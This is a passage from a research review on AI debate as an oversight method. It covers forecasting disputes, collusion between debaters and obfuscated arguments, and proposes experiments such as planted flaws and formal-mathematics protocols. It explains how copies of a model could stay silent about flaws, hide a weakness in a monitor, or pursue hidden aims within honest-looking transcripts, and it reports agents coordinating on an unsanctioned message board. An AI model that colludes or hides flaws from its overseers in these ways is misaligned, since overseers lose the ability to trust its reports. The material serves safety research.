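3. Bob points out that governments abroad repealed four of 20 comparable taxes within ten years. The judge can check this too, and Alice accepts it.
4. Alice puts the chance that the tax survives at 95%, and Bob puts it at 80%. They no longer disagree about any present fact, only about how closely this country resembles the four that repealed their taxes.

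In the prime-counting debate, the last dispute was whether 15 is prime, and the judge could settle it by dividing 15 by 3. This debate also narrows to one claim, but the debaters end up 15 percentage points apart on its probability, and nobody can look up the correct figure. If they differ by the same amount on all five claims, and the claims are independent, Alice's estimates give the plan a 77% chance of success and Bob's give it 33%.

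Even if Bob's estimates are better, he cannot show that anything Alice has said is false. Irving and colleagues suggested making debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent could attack overconfidence. They added that this would need experiments, because people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge. Bob can attack the 95%, but his best evidence is the 20 other taxes, and Alice has already explained why she thinks this one is different.

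Waiting for the outcome would not expose Alice's overconfidence quickly either. The tax's survival is only about 1.2 times as likely on her estimate as on Bob's, so it would be weak evidence about who was right. Thirty independent claims of this kind would give clearer evidence. If each has a 95% chance of coming true, there is an 81% chance that at least 28 will, compared with 4% if each has an 80% chance. Even a scoring rule that rewards honest probabilities therefore needs many resolved claims to distinguish a careful forecaster from an overconfident one.

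The five claims may also fail together, for instance if a recession leads parliament to repeal the tax and families to buy cheaper, sweeter food. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing methods of supervision, including debate, have no satisfactory way to combine uncertain claims that are correlated, and notes that forecasters face the same problem. If Alice and Bob agreed that each claim had an 80% chance of being true, they could still disagree about the plan, because the chance that all five were true could be anything from zero to 80%, depending on how the claims were correlated.

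A dishonest debater can also present a forecast as a story. Irving and colleagues noted in 2018 that in simulations with random events, a debater could choose the events so that every step was plausible but the ending was extremely unlikely. Suppose the plan's success depends on ten events, each with three equally likely results. Alice can describe a path to success on which every step is as likely as its alternatives, although that exact path has only a 1 in 59,049 chance. Bob can answer with an equally plausible path to failure, but a dishonest Bob could give the same reply to a fair forecast. Irving and colleagues left open which rules would prevent this.

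### Why reading and mathematics tasks miss it

Experimenters need answer keys, so they choose questions with known answers. Liu and colleagues used detective stories partly because each has a known solution. The debates in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* were about settled facts, such as whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft. Kenton and colleagues could tell their judge to reject any solution that relied on an advanced outside result without proving it. Mathematicians can meet that standard because a proof, unlike a forecast, can contain everything needed to check it.

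Experiments that hide a story from the judge also fail to reproduce this problem. Both debaters can read the story, so a liar always risks exposure. In a debate about the future, even the honest debater lacks the evidence that would expose a lie.

Longer tasks would come closer to testing such claims, but few exist. METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, has 228 tasks, and only five would take a skilled person 16 hours or more. Sixteen hours, or two working days, is still far too short to reveal a fault that appears after months of use.

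### Replaying the past

The most practical test uses events whose outcomes the experimenter knows but the debaters and judge do not, and tools for this already exist. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) replays the period before each of 230 held-out events to a forecasting agent, withholding the outcome and the betting-market odds. *FutureSim* (2026) also replays world events to test agents. *Future-as-Label* (2026) trains a model by hiding later information from it and basing the reward on what happened. The paper contrasts this with using a model as the judge, which only re-examines the information the forecaster already had. Debate training with a model judge has the same limitation when the question is about the future.

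An experimenter could use such a replay to isolate the effect of delay. The debaters would argue the same question once with documents that stop before the outcome and once with documents that include it. The judge would see only what the debaters quoted, and a checker would stop them from quoting a direct report of the result. If training to win made verdicts less reliable only when the documents stopped early, the missing outcome would be the likely cause.

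Leakage is the main danger, because a model may remember the outcome from its training data. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, avoided this by using questions that resolved in December 2024 and models whose training data ended no later than July 2024. A question's wording can also reveal when it was written, so *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) instructs the model that writes questions from news articles to leave out any hint that the questions were written later. Human judges are harder to protect from leakage because they have lived through the events, so they would need obscure questions, such as whether a small town's bus scheme met its target.

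Avoiding leakage also limits the time horizon researchers can test. In October 2026, they can test a model whose training data ended in July 2024 on a little over two years of unseen outcomes. To test ten-year claims the same way, they would have to train a model only on text from before late 2016, and that model would probably be weaker than current debaters.

Someone also has to decide whether the claim turned out to be true. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) had language models settle betting questions after the event. Independent votes weighted by confidence were right 83.4% of the time, and letting the models discuss until they agreed lowered this to about 76%. Accuracy was above 92% for sports and finance but below 67% for questions about companies and cryptocurrencies. A reward given after the outcome can therefore be wrong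 too. An experimenter could keep only the questions on which the models agreed confidently, where they were right about 98% of the time, but this would favour outcomes that are easy to describe.

### What forecasters have tried

No published study seems to have put two opposed debaters before a judge on questions whose answers became known only later. In one of the nearest experiments, Schoenegger and colleagues compared 38 prompts, one of which told a model to simulate a debate before forecasting. That prompt improved the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, by only 0.003, which was not statistically significant. A single model wrote both sides, all the models are now obsolete, and the questions resolved within about three weeks, so the result is almost no evidence about trained opponents arguing over a distant outcome.

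*Multi-Agent Debate for Explainable Trading* (2026) had several models discuss investments and scored them by their returns in simulated markets. Three agents earned better risk-adjusted returns than one, but four agents that talked for five rounds lost money, and the paper attributes the loss to too much agreement. Those agents sought consensus and had no reward for defeating each other.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a tournament in which subject specialists and generalists with strong forecasting records discussed long-term threats to humanity for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments. Neither group materially changed the other's views. By mid-2025, 38 of the near-term questions had resolved, and *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two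 groups had been about equally accurate overall. These results would have given an outside judge little help in deciding which group to trust on the long-term questions. The tournament had no judge and did not assign anyone a false answer to defend, so it shows only that long, well-motivated argument can fail to resolve such disagreements.

Forecasts can be checked for consistency without waiting for the outcome. A debater who gives the tax a 95% chance of lasting ten years cannot consistently give it a 90% chance of lasting five. *Forecasting Argumentation Frameworks* (2022) used a related idea, re-running four past forecasting debates under rules meant to keep forecasts in line with the arguments for them. Accuracy improved in three, but four debates are too few to establish much. Debate suits this kind of check because an opponent can search for contradictions. But the check cannot settle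 the tax example, because Alice's and Bob's estimates are each internally consistent.

### Simulations and staged projects

When a fault depends on a long sequence of actions, an experimenter can record the whole sequence and show the judge only the beginning. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) did this without a debate. Judging models rated 2,849 actions from 167 attempts at tasks, first seeing only what led up to each action, then progressively more of what followed. In one attempt, an agent had to heat a mug and put it in a cabinet. It put the mug away cold, then took it out, heated it and put it back. When the judge saw only the immediate result of each action, its ratings did not reflect that the heating depended on the steps before it. Seeing the whole attempt helped the judge recognise this. If a judge can miss a connection in such a simple task, it could easily miss a design choice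 that causes trouble thousands of steps later.

A debate experiment could show debaters only the early records of a finished software project, have them argue over whether the design would hold up, and score the verdict against the later records. Bowkis and colleagues propose testing research agents on similar material, namely the notes, code and meeting records of completed projects, and research finished after a model's training cutoff. Finished projects are a biased sample because teams often abandon bad designs early and leave no record of how they would have failed. An experimenter could add projects with planted faults, or run each design under months of simulated traffic.

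In staged projects, debaters could also receive part of their reward at the verdict and the rest later, depending on whether the next stage succeeded. This corrects the incentive only for faults that appear before the final reward, and a debater could learn to favour designs that fail just after it. Delaying the reward also slows training, since a model that waits three months for each reward gets only four rounds of feedback a year.

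Simulation is most useful for outcomes that nobody can observe in the real world. An experimenter can run a simulated epidemic twice from the same starting point, once with a plan and once without it, and compare the outcomes. The result holds only for the simulated world, and trained debaters may learn that world's quirks instead of learning to forecast. Some of the most important claims cannot be simulated well. Bowkis and colleagues point out that a developer cannot safely give an advanced AI system the chance to cause serious harm to see whether it would.

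### What a judge could reasonably know

Supporters of debate can reply that no method of supervision can show a judge the future, and that debate needs only to make the judge as well informed as the debaters. If the debaters' best estimate is that a tax has a 33% chance of working, and the judge reaches the same estimate, the debate has succeeded even if the tax later works. This reply is inferred from the purpose of debate and is not supported by any experiment. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) comes close to it by treating text hidden from the judge as a stand-in for an AI system's own reasons for acting. It also warns that the future gap between judges and AI systems will probably involve much more than hidden information.

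The reply sets a fair standard. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) cites a proof that discussion among agents with no outside source cannot add information about the truth, so a judge who learns only from the debaters cannot end up knowing more about the outcome than they do. But the reply does not show that debate meets this standard. Alice gains by moving the judge towards 77%, whatever she privately expects, and Bob can prevent this only by explaining why 33% is the better estimate. His reasons may be spread over hundreds of past policies, like the clues in the translation example, and the debate may have room for only a few of them.

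Experimenters could test this without waiting ten years. They could train one copy of a model on resolved outcomes, as in *Future-as-Label*, and use its forecasts as a reference for what the debaters could know. Two other copies would then train to win debates on new questions. The reply would gain support if the judge's final probabilities moved towards the reference as the debaters improved. If they moved towards whichever side had the more appealing story, the missing outcome would be doing real harm. The reference would be most reliable for questions like those it trained on. Most of those would have resolved within months, so its skill might not carry over to forecasts ten years ahead.

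## Debaters that cooperate instead of competing

When debaters collude, one has evidence that would expose the other's false claim but doesn't use it. The judge has little protection against this, because debate relies on each side to report the other's faults. Collusion differs from the problem with debates about the distant future, where even an honest opponent may have no such evidence.

### What opposed rewards are meant to prevent

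Kovařík and Carey define debate as a zero-sum game, in which one debater gains exactly what the other loses. No agreement between the debaters can therefore leave both better off. In their model, any change in the judge's belief either helps one debater and hurts the other, or affects neither debater's reward.

A shared goal outside the game changes this. Suppose Alice and Bob have each made a flawed argument, and both know about both flaws. Each can point out the other's flaw or stay silent. Winning is worth 1, losing is worth −1, and an even chance of either is worth 0. In the right-hand column, each debater also gains 3 if the judge never learns of either flaw, perhaps because both want the judge to approve software with a hidden defect.

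| What the debaters do | Rewards with no shared goal (Alice, Bob) | Rewards with a shared goal (Alice, Bob) |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay silent | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |
| Only Alice speaks | 1, −1 | 1, −1 |
| Only Bob speaks | −1, 1 | −1, 1 |
| Both speak | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Without the shared goal, each debater does better by speaking, whatever the other does. With it, Alice does better by staying silent if Bob also stays silent, because she gets 3 instead of 1. If Bob speaks, she should still speak.

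Her choice therefore depends on how likely she thinks Bob is to stay silent. If that probability is p, silence earns her 3p − (1 − p) on average and speaking earns her p, so silence is better when p is above 1/3. If the shared goal were worth 20 to each of them, silence would be better when p is above 1/20.

### How debaters could come to share an interest

Developers often train one model to play both sides, as Anthropic did in 2023 and Kenton and colleagues did in 2026. This makes silence much easier to coordinate. If the model has acquired a goal outside the debate, both copies have it, and each can predict the other well. In the example above, Alice's estimate of p could be close to 1 without the debaters exchanging any messages. Using one model doesn't by itself make silence the better strategy, because training scores each role separately and reinforces whatever wins in that role.

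*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* mentions two standard arguments that even rival AI systems could conspire. They might coordinate without communicating, because each reasons that a similar system will reach the same decision. They might also trust each other after inspecting each other's code. Debaters that exchange only text can't inspect code, but copies of one model are the systems most likely to reason alike.

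The opposing view is that rival AI systems are no more loyal to each other than to people, so developers could give them incentives to betray each other. *Gaming the Future*, a book from the Foresight Institute, expresses the hope that a variety of AI systems will provide checks and balances like those in the American constitution. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) contrasts this hope with a worry of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on AI risk. He fears that powerful systems with different goals would cooperate closely enough to act as one. They might treat each other fairly and still behave towards people like a government that nobody can restrain.

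This worry matters for debate only if the debaters' goals include something besides the verdict. Kovařík and Carey consider a related possibility in an extension of their model, where some of the judge's experiments may have dangerous side effects that bypass the debate and set both players' payoffs directly. Those payoffs need not add up to zero, so if a debate could end in such an event, both players might steer towards it.

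Repeated encounters don't help colluders if every debate is zero-sum, because the total over any number of debates is still zero. They can help when a shared goal is too weak to keep the debaters silent in a single debate. Suppose the goal in the example is worth 0.5 to each debater instead of 3. In a single debate, Alice earns 1 by speaking and 0.5 by staying silent, so she speaks. But if Bob would respond by exposing her flaws in every later debate, speaking would earn her 1 now and nothing afterwards. Staying silent is then at least as good for her if each debate has at least a 50% chance of being followed by another.

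Bob can carry out this threat only if he remembers the earlier debates. Anthropic's 2023 training also gave Alice no reason to fear the threat, because each argument was scored as a separate episode and her reward did not depend on any later debate. Agents that run for longer, keep notes and meet the same opponents again would be more worrying.

### Rules that accidentally reward restraint

The rewards can also give debaters a reason to cooperate. In the agenda behind Anthropic's experiments, a debate can end undecided, and whether this is safe depends on the reward each side then gets. If both get 0, the game is still zero-sum. A developer might instead penalise both sides, hoping to encourage clearer arguments.

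Suppose Bob has found a real flaw in Alice's argument that is hard to explain. If he stays silent, he has a 40% chance of winning. If he tries to explain it, he may confuse the judge:

| Bob's choice | Wins | Loses | Undecided | Average reward if undecided is worth 0 | Average reward if undecided costs each side 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays silent | 40% | 60% | 0% | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Explains the flaw | 35% | 40% | 25% | −0.05 | −0.30 |

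Bob should explain the flaw if there is no penalty, but with the penalty he does better by staying silent. His silence then also benefits Alice, whose average reward is 0.20 if he says nothing and −0.20 if he speaks. The debaters can reach this result without an outside goal or an agreement with each other.

The training runs that Anthropic reported in 2023 departed from strict opposition in a different way. Each argument earned an extra reward from a preference model, which scores how much people would like a piece of text. Both debaters could therefore earn more by writing agreeable prose. This is a mild case, because neither debater needed the other's help to earn the bonus. Anthropic later found that the reward for winning alone produced similar results.

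Penalties for long or badly formatted arguments would create the same problem in later training. In Kenton and colleagues' game, the judge's votes give the two players rewards that always add up to 1. If a developer also reduced each player's reward for every word it wrote, both would lose less by keeping the debate short, and a critic that raised fewer objections would reduce the proposer's penalty by leaving it less to answer. The developer could avoid this by adding each player's penalty to the other player's reward, which keeps the total constant.

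The cooperative training that Lechner and colleagues suggest would go much further and remove the main reason to expect either debater to report the other.

### Silence leaves no trace

Colluding debaters might use explicit signals, such as an agreed phrase that means "drop this point." An overseer might notice such a signal, and developers can make signalling harder. In Anthropic's 2023 design, the debaters wrote their statements without seeing each other's, so neither could respond to a signal from the other.

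Debaters can cooperate without signalling to each other if both know of a flaw and neither mentions it. The transcript then looks the same as if neither had found the flaw, and it may also look the same as a debate with an obfuscated argument. These cases differ in what the debaters knew, which the judge cannot see.

Silence is especially hard to recognise under the original rules because they let both debaters defend the same answer, and agreement on a false answer looks like honest agreement. Irving and colleagues also suggested telling the judge to punish misleading behaviour, even when this leaves the original question unanswered. The threat of punishment gives each debater a further reason to speak up, but the judge can punish only what the other debater reveals.

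Most experiments have avoided the problem by assigning opposing answers, as Michael and colleagues did. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* instructed each debater that winning was the primary objective and forbade it to concede. Under these rules, the debaters must disagree about the assigned question, but they can still leave out things they know.

For example, an experimenter might assign two debaters to argue over which of two programs runs faster, when both programs contain the same security hole. The answer key lists the faster program. The debaters could argue honestly and skilfully about speed, and the judge could reach 100% accuracy, without anyone mentioning the hole.

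Accuracy could fall if debaters withheld objections about the assigned question, but an experimenter would struggle to recognise the cause. Suppose judges are normally right in 85% of debates, and the honest debater deliberately withholds its best objection in 5% of debates. If this changes half of the verdicts in those debates from right to wrong, accuracy falls to 82.5%. Harder questions or a slightly weaker judge could lower accuracy by the same amount. Debaters that cared about a goal outside the debate would also have no reason to withhold objections in a quiz about a short story, because the result wouldn't affect that goal.

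### Honest debates that serve a hidden aim

Even a debate with an honest opponent, true statements and a correct verdict can serve a purpose that the judge doesn't know about. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debater that must show that a bridge is unsafe. Many sets of evidence would prove this, and the debater could choose one that also suggests that neglected maintenance caused the damage, even though nobody asked it about the cause.

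In their mathematical model, a debater can shift each of its statements away from the truth by an amount too small for the opponent to challenge. The shift barely affects its chance of winning, but over many rounds the transcript can convey a good deal of extra information. They propose letting the opponent challenge a consistent shift across several rounds, even when no single statement is far enough from the truth to be challenged alone. This gives the judge more work and limits only the kind of shift they studied.

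The result is theoretical and involves only one debater with a hidden aim, so it isn't evidence of collusion. But it weakens the assumption that a debate is safe if its verdict is correct. If both debaters shared the aim, the proposed remedy would also fail, because the opponent would have no incentive to make the challenge.

### Whether training to win would break the silence

There is a good argument that debaters trained to win would rarely collude. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, his 2022 reply to Yudkowsky, Christiano argues that if developers constantly train AI systems to do impressive things, training will select strongly against systems that hide their abilities while waiting for a chance to cause trouble. The same reasoning applies to a debater that holds back a winning objection. Whenever some variation in its behaviour leads it to raise the objection, it wins more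 often and training reinforces the change, so nobody has to persuade it to betray its partner.

Searching over many critiques should make it even harder for a critic to stay silent about a flaw. If a critic mentions the flaw in only 2% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one attempt mentions it is 64% with 50 attempts and 98% with 200. A selection rule that favours damaging critiques would then pick out the attempt that mentions the flaw.

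The 2026 training experiments fit this view. The critic stopped conceding in Kenton and colleagues' runs and learned the back-stab strategy in Wells and colleagues' runs. In both cases, training favoured winning over agreement. But these models had no known shared goal, so the experiments didn't test whether training would overcome one.

Christiano's post also accepts that training a system to earn reward doesn't generally make it want reward. At some level of capability, systems with very different motives would all perform well in training, because doing so preserves their influence. A pair of debaters might therefore compete hard whenever training could change them and cooperate when they believed it couldn't. Training also can't reinforce an objection that neither debater ever tries, which is the exploration hacking problem described earlier. Opposed rewards are therefore a strong defence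 against habitual collusion, but they work less well against debaters that stay silent only in rare, selected cases.

There is little evidence about whether present models collude in debate. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, call collusion a "clear failure mode" of debate, but they argue for this and don't measure it. They also rate debate as one of the few techniques that could uncover a model that only pretends to share its developers' goals. Debate can do this only if the debaters don't collude, and the model expected to expose the pretence may be a copy with the same hidden goals.

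METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents coordinated on an unsanctioned message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. This happened in a hacking evaluation, not a debate. No debate experiment seems to have reported collusion, but none seems to have used a test designed to find it.

### Tests that might expose collusion

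An experimenter could plant an error in a solution that Alice defends, so that Bob, the other debater, would win by pointing it out. Before the debate, the experimenter privately asks each model to list the solution's errors, and keeps only the cases in which both list the planted one. If Bob then doesn't mention it in the debate, it can't be because he didn't know about it.

Bob might still have run out of room or preferred another objection, so the test needs a comparison. He could face the same solution under the same word limit, but with a fixed, human-written defence in place of Alice. If he mentioned the error in 90 of 100 debates against the written defence but only 60 of 100 against Alice, a copy of himself, something about facing the copy would be making him mention it less often. The flaw would also have to be one that the models might want to hide, such as a weakness in a system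 meant to monitor them, rather than a misplaced minus sign, which they have no motive to hide.

Pairing debaters from different developers would show whether silence about errors depends on shared training. Each model would debate a copy of itself and the other model, and the experimenter would again count only errors that both debaters had named in private. More silence between copies would suggest that they were coordinating or that they misjudged in the same way which errors were worth raising. Equal silence would be harder to interpret, because models from different developers may have learned similar habits from similar data.

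Mixed pairs have drawbacks as a safeguard. In Anthropic's 2023 experiments, verdicts were worse when one debater was much stronger than the other, and separately built models are hard to match in strength. Debaters with different beliefs can also both expect to gain from the same move, even when their rewards are exactly opposed. If each estimates that a confusing digression gives it a 60% chance of winning, neither will object to it.

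A more demanding experiment would deliberately give two models a shared goal. Anthropic's update proposed testing whether debate still works if the models are already scheming against their overseers. The experimenter could train both debaters to pursue the goal of getting the judge to approve programs that use a particular insecure component, and then train them on debate with ordinary, opposed rewards. If they soon began to expose the component, that would support the view that training to win breaks up collusion. The experimenter could also vary the strength of the shared goal to find out how strong it must be for the debaters to keep hiding the component despite debate training.

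Experimenters could also use these models to check whether the other tests work. If the planted-flaw test caught only three in ten pairs that were known to collude, finding nothing with ordinary models would be weak evidence that they don't collude. The same pairs could be used to test methods that look inside a model. Dung and Mai recommend combining debate with *representation engineering*, which looks for patterns in a model's internal activity that correspond to concepts such as honesty. This might detect signs of a flaw in a debater's internal activity even when its opponent doesn't mention the flaw. They warn, however, that using it during training could teach a model to deceive more effectively, so experimenters should reserve at least one detector for testing.

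## Tasks in which an irrefutable argument could appear and be recognised

The planted-flaw test for collusion keeps only errors that both debaters can name in private. A test for obfuscated arguments needs errors that neither debater can name, although both know the conclusion is wrong. Such errors are hard to produce on demand. *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, part of a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, calls for a dataset of debate questions on which a dishonest system could successfully use obfuscation. The closest existing material is probably the few argument trees that Barnes and Christiano published for physics puzzles, including one about a ball on a string.

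### What the task must provide

Barnes and Christiano's account of the problem implies four requirements:

1. The argument is too long for the debaters to check completely with the effort available.
2. No part of it looks more doubtful than the rest.
3. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false. Otherwise, a debater that finds no flaw may simply believe the argument.
4. The experimenter can show afterwards which step was wrong.

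To find a step that the debaters cannot, the experimenter needs either a secret or much more time or computing power than they have.

The fourth requirement matters because the effects of a faulty answer key can look like obfuscation. If the key marks a true conclusion as false, nobody will find a flaw in the argument for it, because there is none. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* describes this problem in a widely used set of 1,140 programming tasks. Some of the tests were wrong, so a proposer could truthfully defend a program that met the written specification but failed the tests. In the team's earlier experiment with the uncorrected tasks, judges approved 90% of failing programs after a debate, compared with 30% after a consultant's opening statement alone. The team then built a corrected version of the task set.

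An answer key that covers only final answers is also a poor fit. Kenton and colleagues point out that a judge who spots a flaw in a solution may still have to work out the answer independently, since flawed reasoning can lead to a correct answer. Working out the answer is much harder than finding one local error.

*FaithSieve* (2026), which evaluates mathematical proofs, uses two scores that would help here. Binary accuracy measures how often a system can tell a valid proof from an invalid one. Exact accuracy also requires the system to identify the first wrong step of an invalid proof. A debater facing obfuscated arguments would score well on the first measure and badly on the second.

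### Numbers with hidden factors

In the simplest task, the experimenter multiplies two large secret primes and gives the debaters only the product. As in the RSA-2048 example, both debaters can tell that the product has factors, but the dishonest debater divides the possible values of the smaller factor into 1,000 ranges and claims, for each range, that the factor is not in it. Exactly one of these claims is false, and the experimenter knows which.

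The experimenter can also control how hard the flaw is to find. Suppose each debater may ask a program up to 50 times whether a particular range contains a factor. If the number is too large to factor in any other way, the honest debater will find the false claim 5% of the time. With 500 questions, it will succeed half the time. If debaters do better than this, the set-up is leaking information.

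This makes number problems useful for testing whether people reading the transcripts can recognise obfuscation, since the experimenter knows that it is present. If they cannot recognise it here, they will not recognise it elsewhere. But a debater's success with hidden factors is weak evidence about debates on ordinary subjects. No published debate experiment seems to have used this task.

### Whether a textbook uses a particular theorem

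Pfau's textbook questions, which he called "proof advice" in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, are much closer to real research. The judge has to decide whether a textbook's proof of one theorem uses another theorem, without seeing the proof.

The fundamental theorem of algebra, which states that every non-constant polynomial has a complex root, can be proved in several ways. One well-known proof uses Liouville's theorem, a result about functions of a complex variable. Another follows a curve and counts how often it winds around zero. If the textbook uses the winding proof, the dishonest debater could claim that it uses Liouville's theorem and present that proof correctly. The honest debater would then have to explain why this book would use the winding proof instead, perhaps because its readers have not yet studied complex functions. The rules would have to forbid quotation, since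 one quoted line would show which proof the book uses.

Both debaters know the answer here, and the answer key is reliable. But the key cannot be used to find a flawed step in the dishonest debater's proof, because there may not be one. The dishonest debater's only false claim is that the book uses that proof. A wrong verdict would therefore show that the honest debater could not convey what it knew, which is a failure of completeness. That suits Pfau's purpose of finding out how often debaters can find stable arguments, but it would not identify an obfuscated argument.

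The choice of books also matters. If 80% of textbooks used Liouville's theorem, a judge could be right 80% of the time by always answering yes, and an honest debater with an unusual book would lose because the judge had reasonably followed the base rate. An experimenter could choose equal numbers of books with each approach, and use new lecture notes that the models had not seen in training.

Even then, the debaters would have read the answer before arguing for it. A model advising on which experiment to run next has no text that contains the answer, and it may be wrong about whether its advice is good.

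### A few long debates between people

OpenAI's physics debates still seem to be the only experiment in which researchers have reported obfuscated arguments. The researchers used a few difficult questions and spent a long time on each. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* used 100 pairs of statements, ten for each of its ten topics, and allowed at most 600 words of argument per debate. This sample is broader, but such short debates leave little room for an argument to become hard to check.

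Barnes and Christiano also proposed two procedures that a new experiment could reuse. Their puzzles were sometimes ambiguous, so debaters could ask a *question-definer* what the wording meant. The question-definer knew no more physics than the judge, and could not favour either side because they did not see the debate. For cross-examination, Barnes and Christiano suggested bringing in a teammate who had seen the debate only up to the disputed statement. The teammate would have to answer from the debater's notes, which gives debaters a reason to write down what they mean.

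UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, another part of the same agenda, notes that more recent human experiments have left out cross-examination, and asks whether its benefit can be replicated. It also proposes having people play prover-estimator debate, and testing how much small changes to a debate's inputs affect the outcome.

The main difficulty is showing where the flaw was. A physics book may contain the right answer to a puzzle, but not an explanation of which step in a particular dishonest argument is wrong. Independent experts would have to look for that step, with much more time than the debaters had. If two debaters and a judge each spend four hours on each of 30 debates, the debates take 360 hours of work. If three experts then each spend ten hours on each dishonest argument, the review takes another 900 hours. The experimenter could greatly shorten the review by including only the arguments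 in which the honest debater failed to find the flaw.

People may also be poor at writing obfuscated arguments, so finding none would be weak evidence about models. The dishonest side could draft its arguments with a current model, which would partly solve this problem while keeping a human judge.

### Mathematics that a computer can check

A formal proof checker makes it easier to find out what was wrong with an argument. In Lean, a program checks every step of a proof, however long it is. Errors in informal proofs can go unnoticed for much longer. Barnes and Christiano mention incorrect proofs that mathematicians believed for years.

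Formally proved theorems could supply true statements with long arguments, and an experimenter could choose ones published too recently to be in the debaters' training data. Long machine-written manuscripts without a formal proof might contain errors that nobody planted, but debaters would not know in advance which conclusions were false. If they found no error in a manuscript, the experimenter could not tell whether they had missed one until someone formalised the argument.

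*Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can find a planted error. The researchers sampled short, medium and long proofs from a collection of real mathematics and changed one random line in each, for example by reversing an inequality or altering a quantifier such as "for all". They asked the models whether the proof was correct and, if not, which line was wrong. Accuracy dropped sharply as the proofs got longer.

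The models are now out of date, so the length at which accuracy fell is of little use. Some of the decline may also have come from noise in the collection, because models reported errors in unaltered proofs too. A more lasting limitation is that changing a line of a proof does not make the theorem false, and a debate about obfuscation needs a false conclusion as well as a broken proof. The four-colour theorem, for example, is true, although the proof Alfred Kempe published in 1879 contained an error that went unnoticed for eleven years.

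Lean's checking can also fail. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes a bug in versions before 4.20.0 that let one command report success without a properly checked proof. At least three proofs claimed by the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on it. The bug is fixed, and Lean's developers and users have since released a stricter checker, but the paper predicts that trained provers will exploit any loophole that raises their reward.

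A second problem is translating claims into Lean. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) stresses that a missing formal proof does not mean a claim is false. The Lean version may misstate the original claim, or the proving program may have run out of time. An experimenter should therefore count a step as false only if Lean has verified a proof of its negation and a person has confirmed that the formal and informal versions agree.

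The table shows how the four tasks compare:

| Task | Long argument | Flaw hard to place | Debaters know the conclusion is false | Key shows the flaw | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden factors | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Illustration only |
| Proof advice | Not necessarily | Often no flawed step | Yes | No | Proposed in 2025 |
| Long human debates | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only after expert review | Run in 2019 and 2020, with new trials proposed |
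| Formal mathematics | Yes | Unknown | If the experimenter tells them | Usually | Error-finding tests run, but apparently no debates |

### A protocol using formal mathematics

The following protocol combines parts of this earlier work. Nobody seems to have run it as a whole, and the numbers are only suggestions.

The experimenters choose 40 recent theorems with Lean proofs. For each, they write a false version, perhaps by dropping a condition, and obtain a Lean disproof. They tell both debaters that the statement is false but do not show them the disproof. If it gave a counterexample, the debaters could test every step against it, and the honest debater could win without finding the flaw. For the same reason, the experimenters should avoid statements with easily found counterexamples.

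The dishonest debater defends the false statement with a list of lemmas, which are smaller claims that together imply it. It writes each lemma in both English and Lean. Lean checks that the statement follows from the lemmas, so at least one of them must be false. No single lemma may imply the statement. The debater writes separate versions of the argument with about 10, 30, 100 and 300 lemmas.

To make the false lemma harder to find, the experimenters generate 50 drafts of each version of the false argument and keep the one for which fresh copies of the model disagree most about which lemma is false. The honest debater writes arguments of the same four lengths for the original theorems. In total, the experiment has 160 false arguments and 160 true ones.

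To build the answer key, the experimenters try to prove or disprove every lemma, using far more computing power than the debaters have and help from mathematicians. They discard any false argument in which they cannot disprove at least one lemma. This will remove some of the arguments with the best-hidden flaws, so the experiment will tend to understate the problem.

**Private search.** Before the debate, each debater tries ten times to name a false lemma. Each attempt uses about as much computation as writing the argument did, and starts without any memory of the others. The experimenters count the flaw as located if the debater succeeds at least five times, not located if it succeeds at most once, and unresolved if it succeeds two to four times.

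In each debate, the critic disputes up to five lemmas and the author defends them. The critic is the honest debater when the statement is false and the dishonest one otherwise. Two judges with mathematics degrees read each debate separately, and after every exchange they give the probability that the statement is true. These probabilities would measure how quickly exploring an argument yields evidence about which debater is dishonest, which Barnes has argued is what matters.

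**Second debate.** The experimenters tell the honest critic which lemma is false and repeat the debate with new judges.

The private search and the second debate separate obfuscation from other causes of a wrong verdict on a false statement:

| Honest debater located the flaw in private | First verdict | Verdict after the honest debater learns where the flaw is | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
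| Yes | Wrong | Not needed | Weak play, or an explanation that failed |
| No | Wrong | Right | A successful obfuscated argument |
| No | Wrong | Wrong | Confusion, because the judges could not follow the explanation |
| No | Right | Not needed | Obfuscation that did not fool the judges |

The second and fourth interpretations also require that the dishonest debater did not find the flaw. If it did find the flaw, it was hiding something it knew, and cross-examination might have exposed this.

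The experimenters should decide in advance what would count as a positive result, such as ten successful obfuscated arguments among the 40 at any one length. A clear negative result might be that the honest debater located the flaw in at least 36 of the 40 longest arguments. The experimenters would also have to report the verdicts on true statements, because judges who rejected nearly all arguments with 300 lemmas would avoid being fooled but would also reject the honest arguments.

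### How success changes with length

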